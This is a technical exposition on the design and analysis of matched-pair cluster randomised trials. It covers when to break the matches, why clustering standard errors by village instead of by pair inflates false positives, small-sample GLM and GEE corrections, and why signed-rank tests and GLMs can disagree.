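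Neil Klar and Allan Donner objected in 1997, as quoted by Imai and colleagues, that matched pairs also make it hard to test whether the effect varies between clusters and to estimate the intracluster correlation. With one treated and one control cluster per pair, the analyst cannot easily separate variation in the treatment effect from ordinary differences between clusters. One alternative is to randomise within small groups of four or more similar clusters. DeLong, Li and Cook (2014), in *Pair-Matching vs Stratification in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, report that the economist Guido Imbens recommended such groups over pairs, although he accepted that pairs give the most precise estimates.

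The most thorough simulations are in *When should matching be used in the design of cluster randomized trials?* by Chondros, Ukoumunne and colleagues. They simulated trials with 4, 10 and 20 pairs and correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They also varied the cluster size and the intracluster correlation, and ran each of the 1,098 combinations 2,000 times.

With four pairs and a correlation of 0.05 or 0.1, the paired analysis had the widest confidence intervals of any method tested. Ignoring the pairs made the intervals about as narrow as those from simple randomisation. With 10 or 20 pairs, such weak matching made little difference, while correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 made the paired analysis clearly more precise. At these stronger correlations, the unpaired analysis was again too cautious, because its 95% intervals contained the true effect in 95.5% to 99.6% of trials.

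Chondros and colleagues also derived a limit on how well matching can work. Even if researchers match perfectly on everything that makes clusters differ, the averages of two clusters will still differ because each contains different people. With m people per cluster, the largest possible correlation is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the intracluster correlation. With an ICC of 0.001, the limit is 0.09 for clusters of 100 people and 0.50 for clusters of 1,000. When residents of the same village are barely more alike than strangers, only very large clusters repay the effort of matching.

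### Unequal cluster sizes

Imai and colleagues reject the advice against matching in small trials because Martin's team assumed clusters of equal size. If the aim is to estimate the average effect per person, larger clusters get more weight, and the relevant correlation is between outcomes weighted by cluster size. Researchers usually know the sizes in advance and can match on them. In the Mexican health insurance trial, the median correlation across 67 outcomes was 0.20 without weights and 0.68 with them. Imai and colleagues calculated that pairing would increase power with only three pairs for more than 85% of the outcomes if the analyst used weights, but for only 4% without them.

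Part of this advantage comes from the unmatched estimator that Imai and colleagues chose for the comparison. It adds up size-weighted outcomes in each arm without dividing by the number of people who ended up in that arm. Even if every household in Mexico spent the same on health care, this estimator would show a difference whenever one arm happened to get the larger clusters. Matching on size removes this noise, but so does dividing by the actual size of each arm, which is the more common method. Imai and colleagues set that method aside for simplicity, though they concede that it may perform reasonably well. The weighted correlations therefore probably exaggerate how much matching improves on an unmatched analysis that divides by arm size. Matching on size is still worthwhile, since Bai and colleagues proved that in large trials it never reduces precision and often improves it.

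### Gains from matching neighbours

In large trials, with 70 or more pairs, the lost degrees of freedom hardly matter. Arnold and colleagues measured the gain from matching in two trials of child nutrition, with 90 matched sets of clusters in Bangladesh and 72 in Kenya. Field workers had grouped neighbouring clusters as they enrolled them, which required no baseline survey. For the reanalysis, each set contained two control clusters and two that received nutritional support.

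Correlations within these sets ranged from 0.15 to 0.65 in Bangladesh and from 0.05 to 0.70 in Kenya, depending on the outcome. The variance of the unpaired analysis was 1.1 to 3.3 times that of the paired one, close to the predicted 1/(1 − r). For 11 of the 26 outcomes, a trial without matching would have needed at least twice as many clusters. Intestinal worm infections and children's length were among the outcomes for which matching helped most. It helped little for infections that affected fewer than 5% of children.

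The gain in precision depended on how close together the matched clusters were. For nearly all outcomes, the resemblance between clusters disappeared within 10 to 20 km. When the team compared clusters within whole districts instead, most outcomes lost some of the gain, and five in Bangladesh lost all of it. Matching on a single health measure would also have been less useful. The team estimated that perfect matching on children's average length would have given no gain for more than half of the outcomes.

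These results come from rural villages with 8 to 12 mothers per cluster, and they may not carry over to hospitals or schools. The original researchers ignored the matching when they calculated how many clusters they needed, and treated any gain in precision from it as a bonus.

### A trial that broke its matches

In *PRISM (Program of Resources, Information and Support for Mothers)*, Lumley, Watson and colleagues (2006) tested a programme to reduce depression after childbirth in 16 local government areas in Victoria, Australia. They formed eight pairs, taking into account location, size, number of births and level of community activity. In one area of each pair, the programme trained doctors and nurses, gave mothers information kits and paid for a community development officer.

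The sample-size calculation required a correlation within pairs of at least 0.3, but the researchers broke the matches in the analysis "to provide more power". The intracluster correlation turned out to be about 0.0012, and areas had about 700 women on average, so no matching could have achieved a correlation above about 0.46. To reach 0.3, the pairs would have had to account for two-thirds of the real variation between areas. Breaking the matches was a reasonable bet, since a correlation below 0.18 would have made the paired analysis less precise than the unpaired one.

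Six months after birth, 15.7% of mothers in the programme areas and 14.9% in the comparison areas probably had depression. The odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.24. The researchers had hoped to reduce depression by 20%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.77.

A reader can check whether the choice of analysis mattered without seeing the data for each pair. If r was zero, having fewer degrees of freedom would make a paired interval about 10% wider on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 0.89 to 1.26. Even a correlation of −1, the worst possible, would lower the bottom of the interval only to about 0.83. The trial therefore rules out the hoped-for benefit whether or not the analyst keeps the pairs.

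### Risk factors and lost clusters

Many trials also collect data on individual risk factors, such as income, which Donner, Taljaard and Klar examined in *The merits of breaking the matches* (2007). DeLong and colleagues summarise the finding: an unpaired analysis gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect but biased estimates of the risk factors' effects. Significance tests for those factors can then have a type I error rate above 5%.

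Whatever the two clusters in a pair share cancels out of the treatment comparison, because one cluster receives the treatment and the other does not. It may not cancel out when estimating the effect of income, because income may be similar in both clusters. Suppose the two areas in one pair are both poor and remote, and remoteness causes depression. An unpaired regression treats them as two independent cases of poverty going with depression, even though remoteness caused the depression in both. The problem is smaller in trials with a few large clusters, because a regression that allows for clustering then relies mostly on comparisons between people in the same area.

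A paired analysis can also become less attractive when clusters drop out, because it usually discards their partners. Suppose a trial has 100 pairs and loses 10% of the clusters in each arm at random. On average, 81 pairs remain complete and 18 clusters have no partner. Heß and Schmidt (2026), in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, show how to use all the remaining clusters. The analyst calculates one estimate from the complete pairs and another from the leftover treated and control clusters, then averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. With r = 0.5, their formulas imply that the variance of this average is 5% lower than that of the estimate from the complete pairs alone, or 18% lower if 30% of clusters drop out.

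This method requires that dropping out be unrelated to the treatment or the outcome. Discarding the partners of lost clusters preserves the randomised comparison in the remaining pairs only if the same pairs would have been incomplete whichever cluster in each pair had been treated. Imai and colleagues defend discarding the partners on the grounds that it preserves the comparison whatever the reason for the loss. But if control villages leave because they received nothing, the remaining pairs are no longer a fair comparison.

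### Can the analyst decide after seeing the data?

Chondros and colleagues say that researchers who want to break the matches must state this when they design the trial. Diehr and colleagues also discussed the more flexible rule of breaking the matches only if the matching "didn't work". For example, an analyst might estimate r from the trial's results and use the unpaired test if the estimate is below the break-even value.

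This rule amounts to always reporting the narrower of the two confidence intervals, so it isn't neutral. With eight pairs, normally distributed outcomes and a true correlation of zero, each test alone has a type I error rate of 5%, while the rule's is about 7%. The increase is modest, but it adds to any caused by other choices the analyst makes after seeing the results, such as whether to use ranks.

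Researchers can acceptably let the data guide the analysis if they fix the whole procedure in advance and account for the selection. *Two-Stage TMLE to reduce bias and improve efficiency in cluster randomized trials* (Balzer, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a procedure, designed for a trial of HIV testing and treatment in 32 matched communities in Kenya and Uganda. The procedure uses the data to choose which baseline characteristics to adjust for.

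A randomisation test is a simple way to do the same for the choice between paired and unpaired analysis. For each of the 256 possible assignments of eight pairs, the analyst re-estimates r, applies the rule and records the resulting t-statistic, then calculates the p-value as in any randomisation test. Because the same rule is applied to every possible assignment, the type I error rate under the sharp null stays at or below 5%.

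## How does a GLM handle pairs and clusters, and when is its standard error too small?

The tests described so far reduce each cluster to one number, such as a clinic's success rate. Many researchers instead fit a regression to individual patients' records, which lets them adjust for age or earlier illness. When the outcome is a count or a yes-or-no answer, they usually use a generalised linear model (GLM).

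### The parts of a GLM

To specify a GLM, the analyst chooses a family, a set of predictors and a link. The family is the probability distribution of the outcome, such as the Poisson distribution for counts. The predictors are variables such as the treatment. The model multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results. The link is the function that relates the expected outcome to this sum.

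A Poisson model with a log link has the form

log μᵢ = α + βWᵢ

Here μᵢ is the expected count for person i, and Wᵢ is 1 in the treatment arm and 0 in the control arm. The treatment multiplies the expected count by e^β, the rate ratio. If β is −0.105, the rate ratio is 0.90, so the treatment prevents 10% of cases.

A logistic model describes yes-or-no outcomes, where pᵢ is the probability of a yes:

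log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + βWᵢ

In this model e^β is an odds ratio. A treatment that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5, while the ratio of the rates is 1.2. Analysts who want the ratio of the rates often fit the Poisson model to outcomes coded as 1 and 0, as in the 2021 trial of face masks in Bangladesh.

Ordinary linear regression is also a GLM. Its family is the normal distribution and its link leaves the expected outcome unchanged, so β is the difference between the averages of the two arms.

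### How pairs and clusters enter the model

None of these equations has a term for pairs or clusters, so whether a GLM is a paired or unpaired analysis depends on which predictors the analyst includes and how they calculate the standard error.

A GLM can include the pairs through pair fixed effects, with one indicator variable per pair. The Poisson model becomes log μᵢ = γₚ + βWᵢ, where γₚ is a separate baseline for pair p. Only comparisons within pairs then affect the estimate of β. The analyst can instead use random effects, assuming that the baselines come from a normal distribution and estimating its mean and variance. Statisticians call a regression with random effects a mixed model or a hierarchical model.

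Everyone in a clinic is in the same arm, so a full set of clinic indicators would absorb the treatment effect. The analyst can instead account for clusters by giving each clinic a random effect or using a clustered standard error. A clustered standard error is calculated from the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and those the model predicts. The analyst works out how much each patient's residual contributes to the error in β, adds up the contributions within each cluster, squares the totals and adds the squares. If residuals within a clinic tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and so is the standard error. This method allows any correlation within clusters but assumes none between them.

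Suppose each of the 16 clinics in the earlier table had 100 patients. A linear regression on all 1,600 patients estimates a treatment effect of 4.25 percentage points in each version below, but the standard errors differ greatly.

| Pair fixed effects | Standard error | Value (points) | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | treats all patients as unrelated | 2.48 | 1.7 |
| No | clustered by clinic | 11.0 | 0.4 |
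| Yes | clustered by clinic | 0.68 | 6.2 |
| Yes | clustered by pair | 0.96 | 4.4 |

The value in the first row depends on the number of patients per clinic. With 1,000 per clinic and the same success rates, it would fall to 0.79, although the trial would still have only 16 clinics. The other three values would not change.

The second row is close to the unpaired t-test, whose standard error was 11.8. The last row's 0.96 is close to the paired t-test's 1.03, and is slightly smaller because the basic formula for clustered standard errors divides by the number of pairs, while the t-test divides by one fewer. Clustering by pair gives 0.96 even without pair fixed effects, so how the standard error is computed can by itself make an analysis paired.

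The standard error in the third row is too small. It is smaller than the fourth row's by a factor of √2, even though both rows have the same data, estimate and pair effects.

### Why clustering by clinic halves the variance

*At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2024) explains this discrepancy. Its result is exact when the two clusters in each pair have the same number of people.

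With pair fixed effects, the regression fits each pair's overall average exactly, so the residuals within a pair add up to zero. If the treated clinic's average residual is +2, the control clinic's is −2. If d is the pair's difference and d̄ is the average difference across pairs, the treated clinic's average residual is (d − d̄)/2 and the control clinic's is −(d − d̄)/2.

The estimate is the treated average minus the control average, so the control clinic's residual enters with its sign reversed. Each clinic in the pair therefore contributes the same amount to the error in the estimate:

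(d − d̄) / 2n

where n is the number of pairs. An analyst who clusters by pair adds the two contributions and then squares the total, which gives (d − d̄)²/n². An analyst who clusters by clinic squares each contribution and then adds the squares, which gives (d − d̄)²/4n² twice, or half as much.

In the eighth pair of clinics, for example, the difference of 8 points is 3.75 above the average. If we leave out the common factor of 1/n², this pair adds 3.75² = 14.1 to the estimated variance when we cluster by pair. It adds only half as much, 1.875² + 1.875² = 7.0, when we cluster by clinic, because we are then treating one piece of information as two independent ones.

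Clustered standard errors are reliable when the treatments of different clusters are uncorrelated. In a matched pair, the two clinics' treatments are perfectly negatively correlated, because a single coin flip decides which clinic is treated and which is not. Researchers often follow the rule of clustering at the level of randomisation. In a matched-pair trial this means clustering by pair, because assignments are independent only between pairs, although the rule can sound like an argument for clustering by clinic.

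Halving the variance divides the standard error by √2, or 1.414, and multiplies the t-statistic by the same factor. An analyst who compares the inflated statistic with 1.96 is in effect comparing the correct one with 1.96/1.414 = 1.39. A large trial of a treatment with no effect will therefore give a significant result about 16.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

The error rate can be lower if the treatment has different effects in different pairs. Pair-clustered standard errors are then too large on average, like those of the paired t-test, so clustering by clinic, which halves the estimated variance, may give a variance that is about right. This does not justify clustering by clinic, because the analyst does not know how much the effects vary.

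The proof concerns linear regression, but a similar calculation works for the Poisson model with a log link. The residuals in each pair again add up to zero. If the treated cluster's expected share of its pair's events is π in every pair, clustering by village gives π² + (1 − π)² times the variance that clustering by pair gives. With equal clusters and no treatment effect, π is 0.5 and the variance ratio is again one half. A treatment that prevents 10% of cases raises it only to 0.501. For the eight pairs of clinics, the Poisson model estimates a rate ratio of 1.08. Its logarithm is 5.3 standard errors from zero with clustering by pair and 7.4 with clustering by clinic.

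### How often the mistake changes a result

De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar tested the theory on data from a microfinance trial with 81 pairs of Moroccan villages and an average of 34 surveyed households per village. For each of 82 outcomes, they kept the recorded values fixed and randomly reassigned the treatment 1,000 times. Any significant result in these simulations is a false positive. The table shows how often each version of the linear regression produced one.

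| Pair fixed effects | Clustered by | 81 pairs | 20 pairs | 81 pairs, 5 households per village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | pair | 5.2% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| No | pair | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | village | 17.0% | 18.4% | 13.9% |
| No | village | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

Clustering standard errors by village gives the overly cautious unpaired analysis of the previous section if the model omits pair effects. If the model includes them, clustering by village produces more than three times as many false positives as it should.

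This mistake was standard practice in economics. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar searched five years of a leading applied economics journal and a trial registry, and found eight matched-pair cluster trials. All eight research teams clustered their standard errors by the unit they randomised, such as the village or school. Six included pair fixed effects in every regression, and a seventh included them in some.

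These seven papers contained 371 regressions with pair effects, of which 161 had shown a significant treatment effect. When the economists clustered the standard errors by pair, that number fell by a third, to 108. For 240 of the regressions, the data were public, so they could recalculate the standard errors, and the count fell from 110 to 74. For the other 131, they predicted the new standard errors from the average change in the first group, and the count fell from 51 to 34. In 54 regressions without pair effects, clustering by pair raised the number of significant results from 31 to 36.

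The 53 results that lost significance may still be true. Most of them would have p-values between 0.05 and about 0.15 after the correction, which is weak evidence in either direction. The 371 regressions come from only seven papers, so the loss of one third may not be typical of other trials.

A reader can often apply the correction without the trial's data. If a trial with many pairs and large clusters reports pair fixed effects and standard errors clustered by village, its confidence interval should be about 41% wider. A reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.12, and a result stays significant at the 0.05 level only if its reported p-value is below about 0.006.

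### When the correction does not apply

The main exception is a regression with one observation per randomised unit, as when the analyst first averages each village's outcomes. Many programs for linear regression multiply the clustered variance by (N − 1)/(N − k), where N is the number of observations and k the number of coefficients. With n pairs, one observation per village and pair fixed effects, N is 2n and k is n + 1, so the multiplier is

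(2n − 1) / (n − 1)

or about 2. This happens to cancel the error from clustering by village. The analyst who clusters by pair and leaves the adjustment switched on makes the opposite mistake and doubles a variance that was already right. The type I error rate then falls to about 0.6% in large trials.

The adjustment shrinks quickly as clusters grow. With an average of m people per village, it is roughly 2m/(2m − 1), or 1.11 for five people and 1.01 for 50. This is why, in the Moroccan simulations with five households per village, clustering by village still gave 13.9% false positives and clustering by pair gave slightly too few. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar recommend clustering by pair without the adjustment when villages have fewer than ten observations each.

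Statistical software differs in whether it applies this adjustment, so two analysts can specify the same regression and get different standard errors. In Stata, for example, the basic regression command applies it, but the command for panel data does not. Programs for Poisson and logistic models generally leave it out, and then clustering by village gives a standard error that is too small even when there is only one observation per village.

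The problem also shrinks when researchers randomise within larger groups. In simulations, including group fixed effects and clustering by village gave a type I error rate of 7.9% with five villages per group and 6.2% with ten.

Moderate differences in cluster size have little effect. If one village in a pair has a share s of the pair's observations, clustering by village captures s² + (1 − s)² of that pair's contribution to the variance. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar show that the fraction captured across all pairs therefore stays between 1/2 and 5/9 if no village has more than twice as many observations as its partner. At 5/9, the type I error rate is still about 14%.

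### Unequal clusters change the estimate too

When clusters within a pair have different sizes, pair fixed effects affect the estimate as well as its standard error. A linear regression weights each pair difference in proportion to

1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two clusters. A pair with 50 people in each village gets a weight of 25, while a pair with 10 and 90 gets a weight of 9, although both have 100 people. This weighting is often more precise, because a village with 10 people gives a noisy average. But if the treatment works better in badly balanced pairs, the regression underestimates the average effect per person however many pairs the trial has. *Robust Design-Based Estimation and Inference for Stratified Randomized Trials* (2024) recommends comparing the average of everyone treated with the average of everyone in the control arm, which avoids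 this bias in large trials.

Bai and colleagues studied the standard error of that simpler comparison. They simulated trials with villages of 51 to 500 people, matched on a characteristic other than size, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. Their own variance estimator groups similar pairs into pairs of pairs, so the analyst can compare two similar treated villages. The table gives the results for a treatment with no effect.

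| Pairs | Clustered by village | Clustered by pair | Estimator based on pairs of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.3% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Clustering by village again made the intervals far too wide. Clustering by pair worked well with many pairs, but with 12 pairs its intervals missed the true effect about twice as often as they should.

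The new estimator has a clear advantage only if the treatment effect varies with the characteristics used for matching. In a second set of simulations, the effect did vary this way, and researchers also matched on size. With 250 pairs, pair-clustered intervals contained the true effect 99.2% of the time, while the new estimator's intervals were 27% narrower and contained it 95.1% of the time.

This advantage partly depends on treating the villages as a random sample from a large population. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar show that without random sampling, the pairs-of-pairs method can also overstate the variance. They tested an earlier version of the method on the Moroccan data, using one average per village. Its false positive rate was 8.3% with 20 pairs and 6.2% with 80 pairs, compared with 5.9% and 5.2% for clustering by pair.

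For trials with fewer than 50 pairs, Bai and colleagues recommend a randomisation test that uses their estimate divided by its standard error. In a simulation with 12 pairs matched on size and another characteristic, and no effect in any village, the test had a type I error rate of 5.3%, compared with 11.4% for pair clustering. When the treatment had effects that averaged to zero, the test's error rate reached 7.0% with 12 pairs of very unequal villages matched on a characteristic other than size.

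### Mixed models and estimating equations with few clusters

When a trial has few clusters, a GLM's clustered standard error is too small even if the clusters aren't paired. Fitting the model pulls its predictions towards the observed data, so the residuals used to calculate the standard error are smaller on average than the true errors. The effect is negligible with hundreds of clusters, but most cluster trials have far fewer.

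Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, compared the main remedies in simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters. One was a logistic mixed model:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Wⱼ + uⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of a yes for person i in cluster j, and uⱼ is the cluster's random effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. A positive uⱼ raises that probability for everyone in the cluster, so the model describes the correlation within clusters directly.

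Another remedy was generalised estimating equations (GEE). The analyst leaves out uⱼ, guesses how strongly people's outcomes are correlated within a cluster, and uses a clustered standard error in case the guess is wrong. If the analyst makes the simplest guess, that outcomes are uncorrelated, GEE is the same as an ordinary GLM with clustered standard errors.

The two methods estimate different odds ratios. The mixed model compares a treated and an untreated person from the same cluster, while GEE compares treated and untreated people across the whole population. The population odds ratio is closer to 1, because averaging over clusters with different baseline risks flattens the logistic curve. With an intracluster correlation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 2 within clusters corresponds to about 1.92 in the population, by the approximation that Thompson and colleagues use.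 A small difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't mean that either method is wrong.

In the third and simplest method, the analyst calculates the log odds in each cluster and compares the arms with an unpaired t-test. Adding half a success and half a failure to each cluster keeps the log odds defined even when there are no events. For all three methods, the researchers took critical values from a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus two. They tried several corrections for the mixed model and GEE and kept the best version of each.

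Thompson and colleagues tested each method on hundreds of combinations of number of clusters, cluster size, event rate and correlation, with 1,000 simulated trials per combination. They called a type I error rate inflated if it was above 6.4% and conservative if it was below 3.6%.

| Method | Combinations with an inflated error rate | Combinations with a conservative error rate |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on one number per cluster | 1% | 5% |
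| Mixed model | 1% | 42% |
| GEE | 6% | 17% |

Although it was conservative, the mixed model had slightly more power on average than the t-test, and 10 percentage points more when cluster sizes varied greatly. GEE had the least power overall. The t-test's main weakness was with small clusters and rare outcomes, where adding half an event to each cluster biased the estimated effect towards zero.

The fitting method also affects the error rate. Adaptive quadrature, a widely used way of fitting the mixed model, gave an average error rate of 7% in trials with 8 or 12 large clusters and a high intracluster correlation. Restricted pseudo-likelihood, which reduces the bias in the estimated variance between clusters, did better. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that mixed models and GEE without small-sample corrections gave too many false positives even with 70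 clusters.

The choice of method can matter much less in a real trial. Thompson and colleagues reanalysed a trial that compared electronic pillboxes with usual care for tuberculosis patients, with nine clusters in each arm. In the pillbox arm, 41% of patients missed more than a tenth of their doses, compared with 59% under usual care. All the methods gave p-values between 0.009 and 0.016.

The simulations used simple randomisation, so the results do not apply directly to matched pairs. For matched pairs, the counterpart of the cluster-level t-test is a paired t-test on the within-pair differences in log odds. With eight pairs, its critical value is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so an analyst who fits a GLM with pair effects, clusters by pair and uses 1.96 will get too many false positives.

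### Pairs without events

When the outcome is rare, some pairs may have no events in either cluster. A Poisson model with pair fixed effects then has no finite estimate for those pairs' baselines. The best fit for such a pair is an expected count of zero, but the model uses the logarithm of the expected count, so γₚ would have to be minus infinity. *ppmlhdfe* (2019), which describes a program for Poisson regression with many fixed effects, notes that finite estimates always exist once the analyst drops certain observations. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that these observations are easy to find when the model has a single set of indicators, such as one per pair.

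Dropping pairs with no events in either cluster does not change the estimated rate ratio, because the model uses only how each pair's events divide between the treated and control clusters. For example, a 4-to-6 split of 10 events is evidence about the treatment. A pair with events in only one cluster stays in the analysis, and pairs with many events count for more than pairs with few.

The dropped pairs still affect the absolute effect size. Suppose the treatment prevents an average of four cases per village in six pairs, and two other pairs have no cases. The average over all eight pairs is three cases per village, but the rate ratio is the same with or without the empty pairs. A linear regression keeps those two pairs and counts each as a difference of zero. A Poisson model with random pair effects also keeps them, because the assumed normal distribution gives every pair a finite baseline.

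Logistic models with pair fixed effects lose more data. A pair drops out if nobody in it had the event or if everybody did. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) gives an example with repeated measurements, where a person whose outcome never changes has an infinite fixed effect and the software removes that person's data. In a trial with one person per cluster, only the discordant pairs remain, as in McNemar's test.

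The ordinary logistic model can still give the wrong odds ratio for those remaining pairs, because it estimates a separate baseline for each pair from just two people. In Wilson's example, only the treated person succeeded in 70 pairs and only the control in 30. The odds ratio within pairs is 70/30, or 2.3, but the ordinary model with pair fixed effects gives the square of this, 5.4. Conditional logistic regression avoids the error by using only how successes divide within each pair, which cancels out the baselines. The Poisson model doesn't need this correction, because its estimate of the rate ratio already depends only on how events divide within each pair.

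## Why can a signed-rank test and a GLM disagree on the same data?

A signed-rank test on pair differences and a GLM on individual records differ in several ways at once. The table lists the usual ones.

| What differs | Signed-rank test | Typical GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One difference per pair, whatever the pair's size | Larger clusters usually count for more |
| Effect | A typical difference | An average difference, a ratio or an odds ratio |
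| Null hypothesis | Differences are symmetric about zero | The average effect is zero |
| Source of uncertainty | The coin flips | A standard error, which may ignore clusters or pairs |
| Power | Limited by the number of pairs | Adjusting for baseline data can increase it |
| Data kept | Drops zero differences and clusters without a partner | Drops people with missing predictors, and sometimes pairs without events |

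### Equal pairs or equal people

Suppose a treatment adds 5 points in each of three clusters of 10 people, and 1 point in each of three clusters of 100. The average effect over clusters is 3 points, but the average over people is 1.4 points, because 300 of the 330 people are in the large clusters. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish the two averages as different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate.

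Which average matters depends on the decision. For a hospital programme meant to prevent deaths, the average over patients matters. For a programme meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also matter, even though researchers record the outcome for each patient.

The signed-rank test uses one difference per pair, so two hamlets can count for as much as two towns. An ordinary GLM on individual records gives each person equal weight. A mixed model does neither, because it weights a cluster of n people roughly in proportion to

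n / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.05, a cluster of 100 people gets about 2.4 times the weight of a cluster of 10. The estimate in the example would be about 2.2 points, which equals neither of the two averages. Adding more clusters would not correct it. Generalised estimating equations have the same problem if the analyst assumes equal correlation between all members of a cluster.

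"Each person" can mean each respondent or each resident. If researchers interview 50 people in every village, an ordinary GLM weights all respondents equally, and therefore all villages equally. To estimate the effect per resident, Bai and colleagues weight each respondent by the village's population divided by the number interviewed.

These choices change the estimand only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. Otherwise, averaging over clusters and averaging over people give the same difference and the same risk ratio, though the odds ratio can still differ.

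### A typical difference, an average or a ratio

Two analyses can give every pair equal weight and still disagree. Suppose the treated village does 1 point worse than its partner in 28 of 40 pairs and 10 points better in the other 12. The average difference is a gain of 2.3 points, and the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.007. In the signed-rank test, the 28 small losses have a rank sum of 406 and the 12 large gains have a rank sum of 414. These sums are nearly equal, so the p-value is 0.96.

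Both calculations are correct. A randomisation test on the average difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the t-test's standard error is not the problem. A ministry that cares about the total benefit should look at the average. The signed-rank result is a useful warning that most villages did slightly worse.

The choice between differences and ratios can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose 10% of people fall ill in one control village and 5% in its treated partner, while in a second pair the shares are 40% in the control village and 46% in the treated one. The average difference is half a percentage point more illness with treatment. But the ratios are 0.5 and 1.15, and their geometric mean is 0.76, which looks like a 24% reduction. An analyst who takes logarithms of the rates before comparing pairs is therefore estimating a different effect from one who compares the rates directly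 by subtraction.

### Why pooling changes an odds ratio

Pooling the pairs can change an odds ratio, even if the treatment multiplies the odds by the same amount everywhere and the arms are perfectly balanced. In the following example, half the people in each arm live in places with a low success rate and half in places with a higher one.

| Places | Control success | Treated success | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
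|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low baseline | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 4 |
| High baseline | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 4 |
| Everyone | 35% | 65% | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The overall ratio of success rates lies between the ratios for the two kinds of place, but the odds ratio is 4 in both kinds of place and 3.45 overall. As in the comparison of mixed models with GEE, averaging over different baseline risks pulls the odds ratio towards 1. This happens without confounding, since the arms contain the same mix of places. Statisticians call measures like the odds ratio non-collapsible.

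A logistic model that includes the pairs estimates the odds ratio within pairs, here 4. A model without them estimates the population odds ratio, here 3.45. The gap grows with the variation in baseline risk. *Making apples from oranges* describes a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds by 10 in a population whose baseline log odds are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The population odds ratio is only about 1.6, because most people's outcomes are almost certain with or without treatment, and multiplying their odds by 10 barely changes their probability of success.

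Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that risk ratios are collapsible, while rate ratios, which compare events per unit of time at risk, are not, though they usually change less than odds ratios do. Analysts can avoid much of the confusion when comparing results from models with and without pair effects by reporting risk differences or risk ratios.

Non-collapsibility affects the size of an estimate more than the evidence for an effect. If the odds ratio is 1 within every pair, it is also 1 in the pooled population. A change in the odds ratio from 4 to 3.45 does not by itself explain why one analysis gives a significant result and another doesn't.

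### Different null hypotheses

When the paired differences aren't symmetrically distributed, the signed-rank test can reject even when the average difference is zero. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) measures how often this happens by simulating differences from a strongly skewed distribution with a mean of zero. The table gives the share of simulated samples in which each test was significant at the 0.05 level.

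| Number of differences | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

More data make the problem worse, because the signed-rank test then detects the asymmetry more reliably. When the distribution was symmetric and there were at least 50 differences, both tests' rejection rates stayed close to 5%, even when extreme values were common.

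Urbano studied comparisons of search systems and concluded that researchers in that field should stop using the signed-rank test. The argument is weaker for a matched-pair trial, because assigning treatment within each pair by coin flip guarantees that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when the treatment affects nobody.

The test is no more reliable for the median. *The robusTest package* (2022) shows that in large samples it detects whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive or negative. The package includes a version of the test with a corrected variance, but the correction relies on a large sample.

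### Standard errors and power

An analyst should check the GLM's standard error before concluding that the signed-rank test missed an effect. The standard error may be too small because it was calculated as if outcomes within a cluster were independent, or because it was clustered by village in a model with pair effects, which halves the estimated variance. With few clusters, it may be too small even if the model is otherwise reasonable.

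Simulations in *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* show how much a small trial's result can depend on this choice. They follow the design of a trial that tested measures against opioid overdose deaths in communities in four US states and did not use matched pairs. The z-test used the model's standard error, while the t-test corrected it for the small number of communities. The permutation test was a randomisation test on the model's residuals. Power in the table is for detecting a 20% difference in deaths.

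| Test | Type I error, all states | Type I error, Massachusetts only | Power, all states | Power, Massachusetts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-test | 7.2% | 11.1% | 82% | 60% |
| t-test | 5.0% | 4.1% | 79% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 5.6% | 5.0% | 74% | 35% |

In Massachusetts, the z-test appears far more powerful than the others, but it produces more than twice as many false positives as it should. The fairer comparison, between the t-test and the permutation test, suggests that relying on the random assignment reduced power by about 5 percentage points.

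Two tests can also disagree when both are valid and almost equally powerful. In a large trial with normally distributed differences, the paired t-test and signed-rank statistics have a correlation of about 0.98. If the t-test has 80% power, only one of the two tests will be significant in about 5% of trials. P-values such as 0.04 and 0.06 from the two tests therefore need no special explanation.

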